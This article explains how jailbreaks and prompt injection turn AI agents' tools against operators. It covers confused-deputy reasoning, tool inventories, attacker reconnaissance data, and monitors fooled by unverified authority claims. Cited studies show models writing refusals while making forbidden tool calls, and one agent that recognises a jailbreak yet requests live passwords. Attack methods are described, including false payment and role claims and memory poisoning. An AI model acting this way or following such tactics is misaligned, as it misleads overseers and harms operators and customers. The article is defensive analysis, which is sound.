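# Jailbreaks that turn an AI agent's authority to act against its owner: how they work and how to limit the damage

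## Agents, jailbreaks and execution authority

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take actions through tools, see the results and continue. The provider is the company that trains the model and offers access to it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The operator is the organisation that builds the model into an agent, gives it tools and makes it available to users. For example, a shop that runs a customer-service agent on an OpenAI model is an operator, and the customers who write to the agent are its users.

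A malicious user can sometimes jailbreak an agent, getting it to break the rules its developers set. When the target is a plain chatbot, the result is text the developers did not want. An agent may also be able to issue refunds or access customer records and company servers, and a jailbroken agent uses that access for the attacker. The damage depends on how easily the model can be jailbroken and how much the agent can access.

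### One turn of an agent

Suppose a customer tells a shop's support agent that a parcel never arrived and asks for a refund. The shop's program sends this message to the model, along with the shop's standing instructions (the "system prompt") and a list of tools that gives each tool's name, description and arguments. One tool issues refunds, which is also an example in OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that names the refund tool and gives an order number and an amount as arguments.

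At this point no money has moved, because the tool call is only text. The shop's program extracts the arguments and runs the shop's code, which logs in to the payment system with a credential the shop has stored. The program adds the payment system's confirmation to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which either replies to the customer or makes another tool call. The loop runs until the model stops making tool calls.

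"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. It requests a tool call, and the program runs it. The model receives only the tool's description and, later, the result, not the code behind it. The payment credential therefore never needs to pass through the model. An attacker doesn't need to steal the credential, only to get the model to produce the right request, because the program attaches the credential automatically. For a few tools, such as web search, the provider's servers run the code instead of the operator's, but the model still only makes the request.

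Since the program stands between the request and the action, the operator can choose how much to leave to the model. OpenAI's guide advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. If the customer has picked the order from a menu, the program can supply the order number itself, and the refund tool then needs no arguments from the model. OpenAI presents this as a way to take work off the model, but it also helps with security, because persuading the model cannot change an argument it does not write. The guide also recommends strict mode, which makes each call fit the declared format but does not stop a correctly formatted refund to a fraudster.

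An agent's execution authority is everything it can make happen with its tools, the credentials behind them, and the data and money they reach. The operator sets this authority when it writes the tools and issues the credentials. The number of tools is a poor guide to it, because one tool that runs any command on a server can give an agent more authority than twenty that each look up a single kind of record.

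### Where the agent's rules come from

The agent's intended behaviour has two sources, the first of which is the provider's safety training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It covers how a model should weigh the wishes of Anthropic, operators and users, and it includes a short list of "hard constraints", for example that Claude should never give significant help to a bioweapons attack. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has a level of authority. Neither users nor operators can override the hard rules, so the model should refuse a request for help with a bomb, whoever makes it. Other rules are only defaults. For example, there is a default against abuse, but a user who asks for a mocking speech about themselves should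 generally get one.

The second source is the operator's rules, which are often written in the system prompt. OpenAI tells developers to use that prompt to describe when the model should and should not use each tool. The shop might write that the agent may give refunds only for lost parcels, and only to the customer who placed the order.

A jailbreak can defeat either the provider's rules or the shop's, and in the refund case it defeats the shop's. The provider does not train the model to avoid refunds in general, so only the shop's instructions forbid a particular refund. The two sets of rules are not fully independent, because the provider trains the model to give the shop's instructions priority over the customer's. Still, a model that reliably refuses to help with weapons may issue a forbidden refund, so a shop should not treat those refusals as evidence that the model will follow its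 refund rules.

Neither provider promises that its training will always make its models behave as intended. Askell and Carlsmith concede that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the document. OpenAI said in October 2026 that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

Both companies also want models to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a case. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* links this aim to the more consequential actions that models now take. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that clear rules "make it harder to manipulate the model into behaving badly," but they prefer judgment in most cases because rules can't cover every situation. Good judgment may protect an operator from a fraud that no rule covers, but the model judges from the facts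 in the conversation, and the attacker supplies many of those.

### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its safety training or its operator's rules forbid. It may be role-play, a disguised request, a long conversation that shifts gradually, or text that another program has optimised for the purpose. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defences. They mainly consider an attacker who, like an ordinary customer of the shop, controls the user's messages and outside material but cannot alter the system prompt, the model or the infrastructure.

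An agent's reply to the user does not always show that the agent has been jailbroken. In experiments with two small models, Mia and colleagues found that an agent's planning, memory and tool use could remain unsafe even where a defence had made the final reply safe. The shop's agent could likewise issue a forbidden refund and then write a correct and polite refusal.

In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the agent's user hides instructions in material the agent reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV that tells the model to approve the application. The candidate has no access to the system, and the recruiter has asked for nothing improper.

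The two terms overlap because "injection" describes how the input arrives and "jailbreak" describes what it gets past. Mia and colleagues classify the route separately, as the user's message, retrieved documents, the agent's memory, a tool's output or a message from another agent. Whatever the route, they count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past the model's or the agent's explicit safety policy and so causes something prohibited. An injection that only redirects a task the agent was allowed to do does not count.

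In the CV example, if the recruiter wrote no relevant rule and the provider's policies do not cover the case, the hidden text has only distorted how the agent does a permitted task, so it is an injection but not a jailbreak. If the recruiter's instructions treat approval as a safety matter and forbid the agent to approve any driver without a licence, the same text is both an injection and a jailbreak when it gets an unlicensed driver approved.

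This definition is workable, but it makes the label depend partly on what the operator wrote down. A shop that never wrote a rule about refunds could lose money to a persuasive liar without suffering a jailbreak in this sense, even though the loss is just as real. That is a reason to write the rules down before testing the agent, since a tester cannot count violations of a rule that nobody has stated.

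Agents also do damage with no attacker involved. The support agent may misread an order number and refund the wrong customer. In a version of the Model Spec that it has since replaced, OpenAI (2025) treated execution mistakes separately from harm a model causes by following a harmful instruction. The difference matters when an operator chooses a remedy. A clearer description of the refund tool may prevent the misreading, but it will do little against someone who lies about who they are. The two cases may look the same in a list of completed refunds, so the investigator also needs the conversation and whatever else the agent read.

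### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

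A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there. It did, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The permission belonged to the compiler, not the user. Hardy traced the trouble to authority "stemming from two sources": the user's, which came with the command, and the compiler's own. The compiler had no way to keep the two apart. A confused deputy is a program tricked by someone with fewer rights into using its own rights on their behalf. The shop's agent is in much the same position. The customer supplies the request, the shop supplies the payment credential, and the payment system checks only the credential.

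Hardy also asked who was to blame. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the engineers later gave the compiler permission to write in its directory. Similarly, a jailbreak that once drew only an embarrassing reply from the shop's chatbot may trigger a payment after the shop adds a refund tool, even if the model and the attack haven't changed.

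Hardy's solution to Tymshare's problem was the capability, a token that both identifies a particular file and carries permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user who has none for the billing file cannot make it the output file. Checking for forbidden file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to write there.

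That fix worked because the compiler's code could keep two tokens apart. David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has no such separation. It receives the operator's instructions together with everyone else's text and predicts the next piece of text from all of them. Training and special markings can make an attack harder, but they don't create a firm boundary. David C therefore rates the potential impact of prompt injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools, and adds that a language model may be the wrong choice if the operator cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The article deals with injection, but the reasoning seems to apply equally to a jailbreak that the user types in. Older security methods still work in the program around the model, because that program is ordinary code.

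One of those methods is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. A backup program doesn't need to install software, for example. Tymshare's compiler needed to write one statistics file but had permission for a whole directory. Narrower permission would have protected the billing records, but as Hardy points out, the statistics file would still have been exposed because a user could have named that file instead.

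So least privilege limits the loss but doesn't prevent the confusion. If the shop caps each refund at fifty dollars, a successful jailbreak can still produce a fifty-dollar refund, and perhaps several. The rule is also harder to apply to an agent than to a compiler, because operators often want agents to handle requests they can't list in advance and are tempted to grant broad access.

### Borrowed authority and borrowed skill

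Some attackers want borrowed authority, meaning access that the agent has and they lack. A caller might talk a clinic's booking agent into reading out another patient's appointments, which the caller could not have opened directly. Attackers who took over Instagram accounts gained this kind of authority.

Other attackers want borrowed skill, meaning they already have the tools and access they need but want the agent to do the work. A thief with a stolen password to a company's server might have a coding agent search thousands of files for the ones worth selling. The agent saves the thief weeks of reading and perhaps supplies expertise the thief lacks. This kind of help is the main use of coding agents in espionage and crime.

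These two cases call for different defences. The clinic controls its agent's authority and can reduce it. If the booking tool returns only the appointments of the patient who has logged in, a caller can jailbreak the model completely and still learn nothing about anyone else through that tool. The thief, by contrast, operates the coding agent, chooses its tools, supplies the password and runs the program, and can remove any restriction in it. The remaining obstacles are the provider's safety training, the chance that the provider will notice the misuse and close the account, and the security of the company that owns the server.

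An attack can also exploit both an agent's access and its abilities. For example, an employee who is not allowed to open a payroll database could use the employer's coding agent to search it. The employer can stop this by removing the agent's access to the database. If the employee already has a copy of the data, however, removing access is too late, because the employee can use any capable model to search the copy.

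## Listing what the agent can do, and why attackers want to know it first

An operator cannot reduce an agent's authority without knowing how much it has. An inventory is a table with one row for each tool, showing the worst that someone could do with it. Making one is mostly clerical work and requires no knowledge of jailbreaks. Attackers do a rougher version of this from outside.

### Drawing up the inventory

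The operator starts with the list of tools that the program sends to the model, because the model can request nothing else. For each tool, the operator notes whose credentials it uses, which records it can reach, whether anyone can reverse its effects, the largest loss a single call can cause, and how many calls the program will run in an hour.

The answers should come from the code and from the permissions on each account. A tool called "look up order" may log in to the database with an account that can also delete orders. The extra permission has no effect while the tool runs one fixed query, but it matters if the tool accepts queries written by the model, or if a programmer later extends the tool without checking the account's permissions. A tool can reach every record it would return for any argument, including records that a well-behaved agent would never request.

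Take an invented shop whose support agent can read any order, refund up to €500, change the email address on an account and send mail. Its inventory might look like this:

| Tool | Credential | Reach | Can the shop reverse it? | Largest loss per call | Hourly limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Shop's database account | Every customer's orders | No | One customer's name, address and purchases | None |
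| Refund an order | Shop's payment account | Every order | Rarely, once the money has gone | €500 | 60 |
| Change an email address | Shop's account system | Every customer account | The address, but not what someone did with the account in the meantime | Control of one account | None |
| Send mail | Shop's mail account | Any address | No | One fraudulent message from the shop's real address | None |

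The refund row is the easiest to turn into money. At 60 refunds an hour of up to €500 each, a day of unnoticed misuse could cost at most 60 × 24 × 500 = €720,000. To reach that maximum, an attacker would need enough orders worth €500 and a way to collect the money, and some payment systems send refunds only to the card that paid. The maximum is still the right figure to write down, because those obstacles depend on the attacker, while the shop itself sets the cap and the hourly limit.

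The 24-hour figure is the least certain of the three. If the fraud starts on a Friday evening and nobody checks the refunds until Monday morning, 60 hours later, the loss could reach €1.8 million. The hourly limit also needs checking, because if the program counts the 60 refunds per conversation, an attacker can get another 60 by opening a new one.

The losses from the other rows are harder to estimate in money, but they may be just as serious. With no hourly limit, an agent that reads one order a second can read 86,400 in a day, which may be every order the shop has. Someone who controls an account's email address can often reset its password.

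Tools can also do more damage together than separately. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) suggests imagining that you have a key giving direct access to every tool the agent has, and asking which calls you would combine. In the shop, a fraudster could use the order records to see what each customer had just bought, then use the mail tool to write to them about it from the shop's own address. The operator should list such combinations under the table, since no single row shows them.

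### Authority that is easy to miss

Some of an agent's authority comes from accounts that existed before it. A service account, which is a login that belongs to a program rather than a person, may still have permissions from every earlier project that used it. People who build agents on Microsoft's Copilot Studio often embed credentials in the tools they define, according to Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Already Scanning For Your AI Deployments and Middleware*. A call to one of those tools may therefore run with the organisation's credentials, no matter who is using the agent.

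For shell access, meaning a tool that runs commands on a computer, the row should include every file the account can open, every password stored in those files and every other machine the account can log in to. A tool that only fetches web pages can give nearly as much access. Cloud servers can get a token for their own service account from an internal address, and Santander Pelaez (2026) warns in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* that a tool that can fetch any address may fetch that token.

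What an agent stores in memory can affect its later conversations. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) presents ten simulated agents for attackers to practise on. One is a personal assistant with long-term memory, and the attacker's aim is to plant an entry that makes it talk only about Winnie the Pooh. A more serious attack on a shop's agent would plant an entry describing a generous refund policy that the shop never adopted. The inventory should state who can cause the agent to write to its memory and whose conversations use those entries.

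An agent that can instruct other agents may also gain the use of their tools. Bazinska and colleagues describe a hypothetical trading system in which a research agent reads the web and writes reports, and a trading agent buys and sells based on those reports. The research agent has no power to trade, but if text on a web page can influence its report enough to change a trade, whoever wrote the page may be able to place an order. The research agent's inventory should therefore include the trading agent's tools.

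Programs other than the agent may also be able to call its tools. Many operators connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that lets any connecting program get a list of what a tool server offers. The standard does not enforce a login. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 MCP servers reachable from the internet in April 2026, after four days of scanning, and 11,379 of them offered at least one tool. An attacker who finds a tool server with no login doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can call its tools without going through a model that might refuse. The inventory therefore needs another column for who else can reach each tool.

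### Why an attacker would start with the tools

A jailbreak's value to an attacker is roughly the value of the best action the agent can then take, multiplied by the chance that the agent takes it. If one attempt in a hundred wins a €500 refund, each attempt is worth €5 on average, and a program can make attempts for much less than that. If the agent can only give the shop's opening hours, the same jailbreak gets the attacker only an embarrassing screenshot. An attacker with limited time therefore has good reason to find out what an agent can do before choosing how to persuade it, whether by role-play, disguise or machine-optimised text.

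The agent's tools also determine what an attacker can usefully ask for. If no tool exports the customer database, asking for it will fail even if the agent agrees. Amit, who works for the security company Akamai, gives an example using a fictional AI travel agent called Varda. Varda may not book a flight until there is a payment on record, and its booking tool requires a payment reference. An attacker who knows both facts can convince Varda that the customer has already paid, then ask for the ticket as any customer would, without arguing against the rule. In Amit's scenario, Varda issues the ticket because the booking system doesn't check the reference against the payment records.

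Varda handles requests for tickets all day, and this one looks the same whether or not the customer has paid, so Varda has little reason to refuse it.

But Varda is invented, so it can't show how much such tailoring helps in practice. Bazinska and colleagues, who work at the security company Lakera, ETH Zürich and the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 947 people to attack simulated agents in a game, and gave each player a description of the application and a goal. Players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which only 10,935 (5.6%) succeeded, even though every player knew what the agent was for. The attacks became substantially weaker when the researchers moved them to other settings, which suggests that a good attack depends on the details of its target. But no group played without the descriptions, so the game didn't measure how much the descriptions helped.

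### What assistants reveal when someone asks

In 2026 Akamai tested how much an attacker could learn from chat assistants just by asking. Its red team, which attacks systems to test them, put simple questions to assistants on more than 170 websites, without using jailbreaks or building up to a question over several messages. All the assistants came from outside suppliers, which Akamai expected to be more careful than companies that build their own.

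| Question to the assistant | Answered | Share of those answers that were "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| What can you do? | 85% | – |
| What are you not allowed to do? | 40% | – |
| Can you search documents or a knowledge base? | 54% | All |
| Does your platform connect to ticketing, support or documentation systems? | 56% | 37% |
| Do you have access to confidential data? | 73% | None |
| Can you act through tools or connected systems? | 45% | 24% |

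Akamai counts any answer as a success for the attacker, including a plain "no". When asked about tools, 45% of the assistants answered, but only 24% of those, or about 11% of the total, said they could act through tools. When the team asked a smaller group to list their tools, half gave something like a list. Much of what the assistants said about their abilities may already have been on the website's help page.

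No assistant said it had access to confidential data, but when Akamai examined some by hand, it found clear signs that their tasks required such data. An operator who draws up the inventory by asking the agent may be falsely reassured in the same way.

Asking about connected systems can reveal a path for indirect prompt injection. If support tickets are automatically added to the material an assistant searches, the assistant may later read text that a customer wrote in a ticket.

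Akamai sells a firewall for AI applications and recommends it for detecting this kind of questioning, so it has an interest in making harmless-looking questions seem dangerous. Its numbers show what assistants will say, but not how often attackers ask or whether the answers have ever helped in a real attack.

### What attackers have been looking for

Lakera's *Q4 2025 AI Agent Security Trends* reports that nearly 60% of the attacks the company observed over 30 days in late 2025 tried to extract the system prompt. This is consistent with attackers wanting to learn what an agent can do first, since a system prompt often describes the agent's tools and rules. Lakera calls it a "blueprint" for an attacker, and also reports a meaningful share of probes that seemed designed only to find out what the model would refuse.

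The 60% is hard to interpret. The report's summary describes the data as production traffic, but Lakera's own article on the findings says they also include data from its hacking game, Gandalf: Agent Breaker, and SecurityBrief's *Attackers target AI agents with prompt & tool hacks* (2026) confirms this. The game's designers tell players what to steal. In the version that Bazinska and colleagues studied, one of the ten goals was to extract a cycling coach's system prompt and another was to extract a shopping agent's tool list. The figure therefore reflects the designers' choices as well as the attackers'. Lakera sells protection against these attacks, and its owner, Check Point, is also a security vendor.

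Records from decoy servers, or honeypots, avoid the problem of the game, because anyone who contacts one has chosen to. GreyNoise, which sells data about internet scanning, ran decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on your own machines. The decoys recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, of which 80,469 came from two internet addresses over eleven days. GreyNoise believes whoever controlled those addresses was looking for misconfigured servers that would give away access to paid models. It says security researchers were probably behind a separate campaign in the same data.

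The most common messages sent to the decoys were "hi" and a question about how many states the United States has. The replies can help identify which model is answering, but they reveal nothing about its tools. The messages therefore give little support to Zenity Labs' interpretation that the senders were trying to learn what an agent could do and what knowledge it might expose. These attackers seem to have wanted free use of a model more than an agent's authority to act for its owner.

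The most independent data come from *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), a study in which researchers at the Technical University of Denmark ran four similar decoys for 84 days from June 2026. The decoys recorded 290,887 interactions, 79% of which were only requests for the server's list of models or software version. Most of the prompts were trivial, such as small sums or requests to repeat a word. A few senders tried to give the model tools for reading and writing files, apparently to turn it into an agent, and only 19 prompts tested whether it would produce harmful content. Some of the traffic probably came from legitimate services that map the internet. This is good evidence that people survey AI systems on a large scale before they do anything else, but the decoys imitated bare model servers, with no refund tool or customer records to discover.

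Decoy tool servers give more direct evidence, and the activity they record has changed quickly. When GreyNoise put MCP decoys online in 2025, scanners found every one within days, but nobody tried an attack specific to MCP. By July 2026, Santander Pelaez found that 49 addresses had tried to open an MCP connection to one small web host that had no MCP server. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* relays results from another decoy, which unnamed researchers ran from May to July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it and 24 exploited it, running 628 shell commands, reading files 255 times and looking for stored secrets 248 times. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. Attackers then tried three stolen credentials on a live Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run AI models there.

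Criminals have also automated the search for tools they can misuse. Datadog's *N4D Mesh Controller* (2026) describes malware that connects to open tool servers, requests the list of tools, picks out those that look dangerous and calls them. Datadog, which sells security products, ran a current sample in its laboratory against a decoy that offered only a harmless command tool. The malware called the tool and sent the result back to its controller. Because the decoy had only one tool, the test confirmed the sequence of steps but not the malware's ability to choose between tools.

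QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* examined the same operation and found command tools on MCP servers at the top of the botnet's list of attack methods. QiAnXin XLab concludes from the data the malware collects that the operators care less about the infected machine than about the cloud credentials, cluster privileges, AI models and usable tools on it. But Forkast reports that MCP made up only 0.78% of the botnet's observed attack traffic, compared with 30.31% for Docker, a widely used system for running software in containers.

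This malware is the clearest case of attackers looking for authority first, because it begins its attack on a tool server by listing the tools. But it never has to persuade a model. It is less certain that people who jailbreak customer-facing agents work in the same order, because the evidence is mainly Lakera's mixed data and demonstrations by companies with a commercial interest.

### Whether hiding the tool list helps

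An operator might instruct the agent never to reveal its tools. This is easy to do and probably stops some casual attackers, and customers don't need to see the tools' internal names or exact arguments. But the model needs the tool descriptions to make calls, so the operator can't remove them. An attacker who can talk the agent into a forbidden refund can probably talk it into describing the refund tool as well.

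Ordinary use also reveals a lot about an agent. A customer who receives a refund through the chat learns that the agent can arrange refunds, and one whose request fails may learn from the explanation which rule blocked it. In the Varda scenario, the attacker learns what a genuine payment record looks like by paying for a booking. Varda's chat window doesn't display the internal code for each flight offer, but Varda supplies it when the attacker asks, because nobody had marked it as sensitive. Even without using the agent, a fraudster could guess that a shop's support agent handles refunds.

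Secrecy also doesn't reduce the potential losses listed in the inventory. Even if only one attacker in a thousand works out how to use the refund tool, that attacker can still take up to €720,000 in a day. Amit concludes that a sound design has the systems behind the tools check each request, rather than relying on the model to keep secrets or enforce payment rules. For the same reason, passwords and keys don't belong in the system prompt. A tool server should require a login, which works even if the attacker knows every tool's name.

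Defenders can also watch for people who ask about the agent's tools, but honest customers want to know what an assistant can do too. Zenity Labs warns that searching the logs only for known probing questions would probably produce many false alarms, and advises combining these searches with other signs, such as tool calls that contain unfamiliar web addresses.

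## How a jailbreak becomes an action

An inventory shows what an attacker could gain from an agent, but the attacker still has to get the model to request the right action. The agent's loop has no separate step for deciding whether a request is acceptable before acting on it. The model writes its output piece by piece, and that output can contain text for the customer, a tool call, or both. The program runs any tool call it finds there, even if the text refuses the request, so a customer can be told no and still receive the money.

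### Refusing in words while acting

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often models do this. In February 2026 they tested the six models in the table below as assistants in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computing infrastructure. The legal assistant, for example, could search a law firm's case files. All the tools were mock-ups that returned invented records.

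For each field, the researchers wrote seven attacks and two legitimate requests. The attacks included a false claim of authority, an invented emergency, an instruction to play a character with no rules, and a plain request for forbidden data. They combined each attack and each legitimate request with three system prompts, two phrasings and three levels of enforcement, and ran every combination three times. This gave 17,420 usable data points, of which 13,533 were attacks.

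Every run got two scores. Ordinary code compared each tool call with a list of forbidden actions. A second check searched the model's final message for refusal phrases and personal details the researchers had planted in the records. A model could therefore pass the check on its message while making a forbidden tool call, which Cartagena and Teixeira call a "GAP".

The table gives the share of attack runs in which each model attempted no forbidden call. The neutral prompt told the model to use its tools to help. The safety-reinforced prompt also told it to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and to explain its refusal if the request seemed to break privacy rules. The tool-encouraging prompt urged it to call tools early and often.

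| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety-reinforced prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 points |

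Even with the safety-reinforced prompt, models attempted a forbidden call and then refused in their final message in 219 cases, about 5% of the attack runs with that prompt. All six models did this. They attempted one forbidden call in 167 of the cases and two in the other 52. Nearly half of the cases came from the legal field, where models readily write a refusal when privilege and confidentiality come up.

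A more common failure than refusing while acting was to make a forbidden call and then repeat the planted personal details in the reply. With the neutral prompt, every model except Claude did this in 42% to 57% of attack runs. Anyone reading the replies would notice this failure, whereas a refusal looks like a success even when the model has also made a forbidden call. With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times and made a forbidden call in 211 of those cases (79%). Claude did so in 7% of its refusals with the same prompt.

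Changing the wording of the system prompt shifted scores by between 21 points (Claude) and 57 points (GPT-5.2), so a few sentences from the operator can matter as much as the choice of model. It is less clear that the better prompts improved the models' judgment. Among runs with the neutral prompt in which a model called at least one tool, only 11% to 24% were free of forbidden calls, and Claude's lead mostly disappeared. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that the higher scores largely reflect models using their tools less. However, calling no tool is often the right response to a forbidden request, so leaving out those runs also leaves out the cleanest refusals. DeepSeek's results support their conclusion better. Its score rose from 21% to 50% when the prompt encouraged it to use tools, apparently because it made about half as many calls of any kind, a drop the researchers could not explain.

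The experiment also compared runs with no enforcement, runs in which a program silently logged forbidden calls, and runs in which it blocked them. Blocking did not detectably reduce the number of runs with a forbidden attempt. No model's rate changed by more than 4.5 points, although the test could reliably detect only effects of about 10 to 13 points or more. This result is unsurprising because a model learned about the blocking only when one of its calls was blocked, and by then the run already counted as an attempt. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model that knew about the block in advance would try less often. Blocking did reduce leaks of personal details in the replies, by 6 to 31 points with the neutral prompt.

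A model can recognise an attack and go ahead anyway. By a rough keyword count, Claude did this in 222 of its 254 unsafe runs. In one infrastructure run, Claude identified the request as a jailbreak in its written reasoning and listed reasons not to go along with it. It then decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission", and asked for four passwords and keys from live systems. In that run the controls existed and blocked the calls. But if an operator relies on the model's caution while the model relies on controls the operator never built, the operator has no protection.

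The study's mock tools returned data without requiring a login, so the results count attempts, not actual harm. The search for refusals used fixed patterns, which miss unusual wording. When the researchers checked a sample with another model, the two methods agreed 97.1% of the time, and 135 of the 140 disagreements were refusals that the patterns had missed, so 219 is probably an undercount. In some of the 219 cases, though, the model may have looked at the data and then decided not to share it, because the final message comes after the tool calls. That would be a lesser failure for a tool that only reads records, but a refund tool would already have sent the money. The forbidden-action rules also flagged 3.8% of legitimate runs overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek's. Providers have released newer models since February, so the general pattern is now more useful than the rates for particular models.

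### Why refusals in chat may not carry over to tools

Some models refuse a harmful request in chat but act on it when they have tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on matched harmful requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of how it did with tools. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat and had the worst result with tools, while Command R 7B refused 67% and had the best. Command R's result is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

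The versions with tools also named particular tools in the request, so Gupta and colleagues could not separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm, a public collection of harmful tasks for agents, changing one thing at a time. A system prompt that only told the model to behave like an agent had little consistent effect on refusals. Showing the model the relevant tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even when it was told to answer in ordinary prose. Telling the model to call the tools lowered them further. Overall, Gemma 4 12B's refusal rate fell from 93.5% to 78%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 94% to about 10%.

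An operator who tests a model in a chat window before connecting its tools may therefore see it refuse requests that the finished agent would accept.

Rodríguez and colleagues found evidence that models still recognise harmful requests when they have tools. Just before the first word of output, the models' internal activity contained a signal that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, both in chat and with tools. In chat, the models refused even when this signal was fairly weak, but with tools they tended to comply until it was much stronger. Among the third of harmful requests with the weakest signal, refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43 to 98 percentage points.

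Nobody has established where this higher threshold comes from. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that writing text and choosing tool calls are partly separate processes inside the model. Safety training has mostly rewarded good text, so it may have affected what the model writes more than which actions it chooses. This is plausible, but they measured only behaviour and call it a hypothesis. Rodríguez and colleagues looked inside the models but could not say which stage of training was responsible.

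The separation between words and actions can't be complete, because training on words alone sometimes changes actions. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, studied seven open-weight models with a tool that fetches web pages. When a model called the tool for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6% of the time. The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary exchanges, none of which contained tool calls. In three of the models, harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, and the models still made at least 94.9% of the legitimate calls. In the other four, the training damaged ordinary tool use, so the experiment provides little evidence about them. The researchers trained each model only once and describe the experiment as a pilot.

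Gupta and colleagues tried to fix the problem by strengthening the internal signal that accompanies refusals until it was as strong as it had been in chat. In four of the five models, this prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls. In the fifth, Gemma 3 27B, it prevented 90%, but almost always by stopping the model from calling any tool. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than whether it chooses a safe action.

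Most of this research uses openly harmful requests, but a refund request isn't openly harmful. Nawal and colleagues found that the action a user asked for affected the decision to call a tool more than the topic did (19 points against 8). Neither the action nor the topic helps a shop's agent much in spotting fraud, because an honest customer and a fraudster ask for the same action on the same topic and differ in whether their story is true.

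### False roles and false events

Suppose a customer tells the shop's agent that she is the shop's manager. To check her claim, the agent would need to know which account she has logged in to and what role the shop has given that account. The shop's program often has this information, but the model receives it only if the program passes it along. Otherwise, the model can judge the claim only by how much she sounds like a manager.

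*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) points out that an agent can correctly say it has no way to verify a user's claim to be its developer. But training also makes language models good at inferring people's roles and authority from how they write, and that inference can keep influencing the conversation after the agent has said this. The article's experiments tested how four hosted assistants and Llama 3.2 treated a claimed identity in conversation, and did not involve breaking into any system behind them.

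A claim of permission becomes more dangerous when the agent passes it on without saying that it is unverified. Some operators use a second model as a monitor, which reads a summary of the agent's actions and approves or rejects them. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) removed only the wording that marked the claim as unverified, leaving the action and the claim itself unchanged. Approval of risky actions rose from 5% to 60% with Llama 3.1 8B as the monitor, and from 9% to 98% with Qwen2.5 14B. Two hosted models showed similarly large changes. In the shop, one round of summarising could turn "the customer says a manager approved this" into "a manager approved this".

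Hu also tried telling the monitors to reject any authorisation that nobody had verified. Some still approved risky actions, while others began to reject legitimate ones. The instruction didn't tell the monitors where an authorisation came from, so Hu recommends that the program record the source of each one and keep that record attached to the claim wherever it is passed.

Other attackers lie about events instead of about themselves. The invented travel agent Varda issued a ticket because the customer had convinced it that the payment had already gone through. An agent with a tool for looking up payments could check this claim against the payment records, but it may not do so because the customer's statement already seems to answer the question.

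Some events leave no record. A customer may say that a parcel arrived soaked, or that someone in the shop promised a refund over the phone. A human clerk couldn't look these up either, but could ask a colleague about the phone call. The agent can do that only if the operator has given it a way to ask. Otherwise, better judgment in the model won't help much, and the shop has to decide how much money to risk on an unsupported claim.

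### Harm spread over several requests

An attacker can also divide a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. Looking up an order and changing the email address on an account are both routine, but together they can help a thief take over someone else's account. To recognize the danger, the agent would need to know about all the steps and what they accomplish together.

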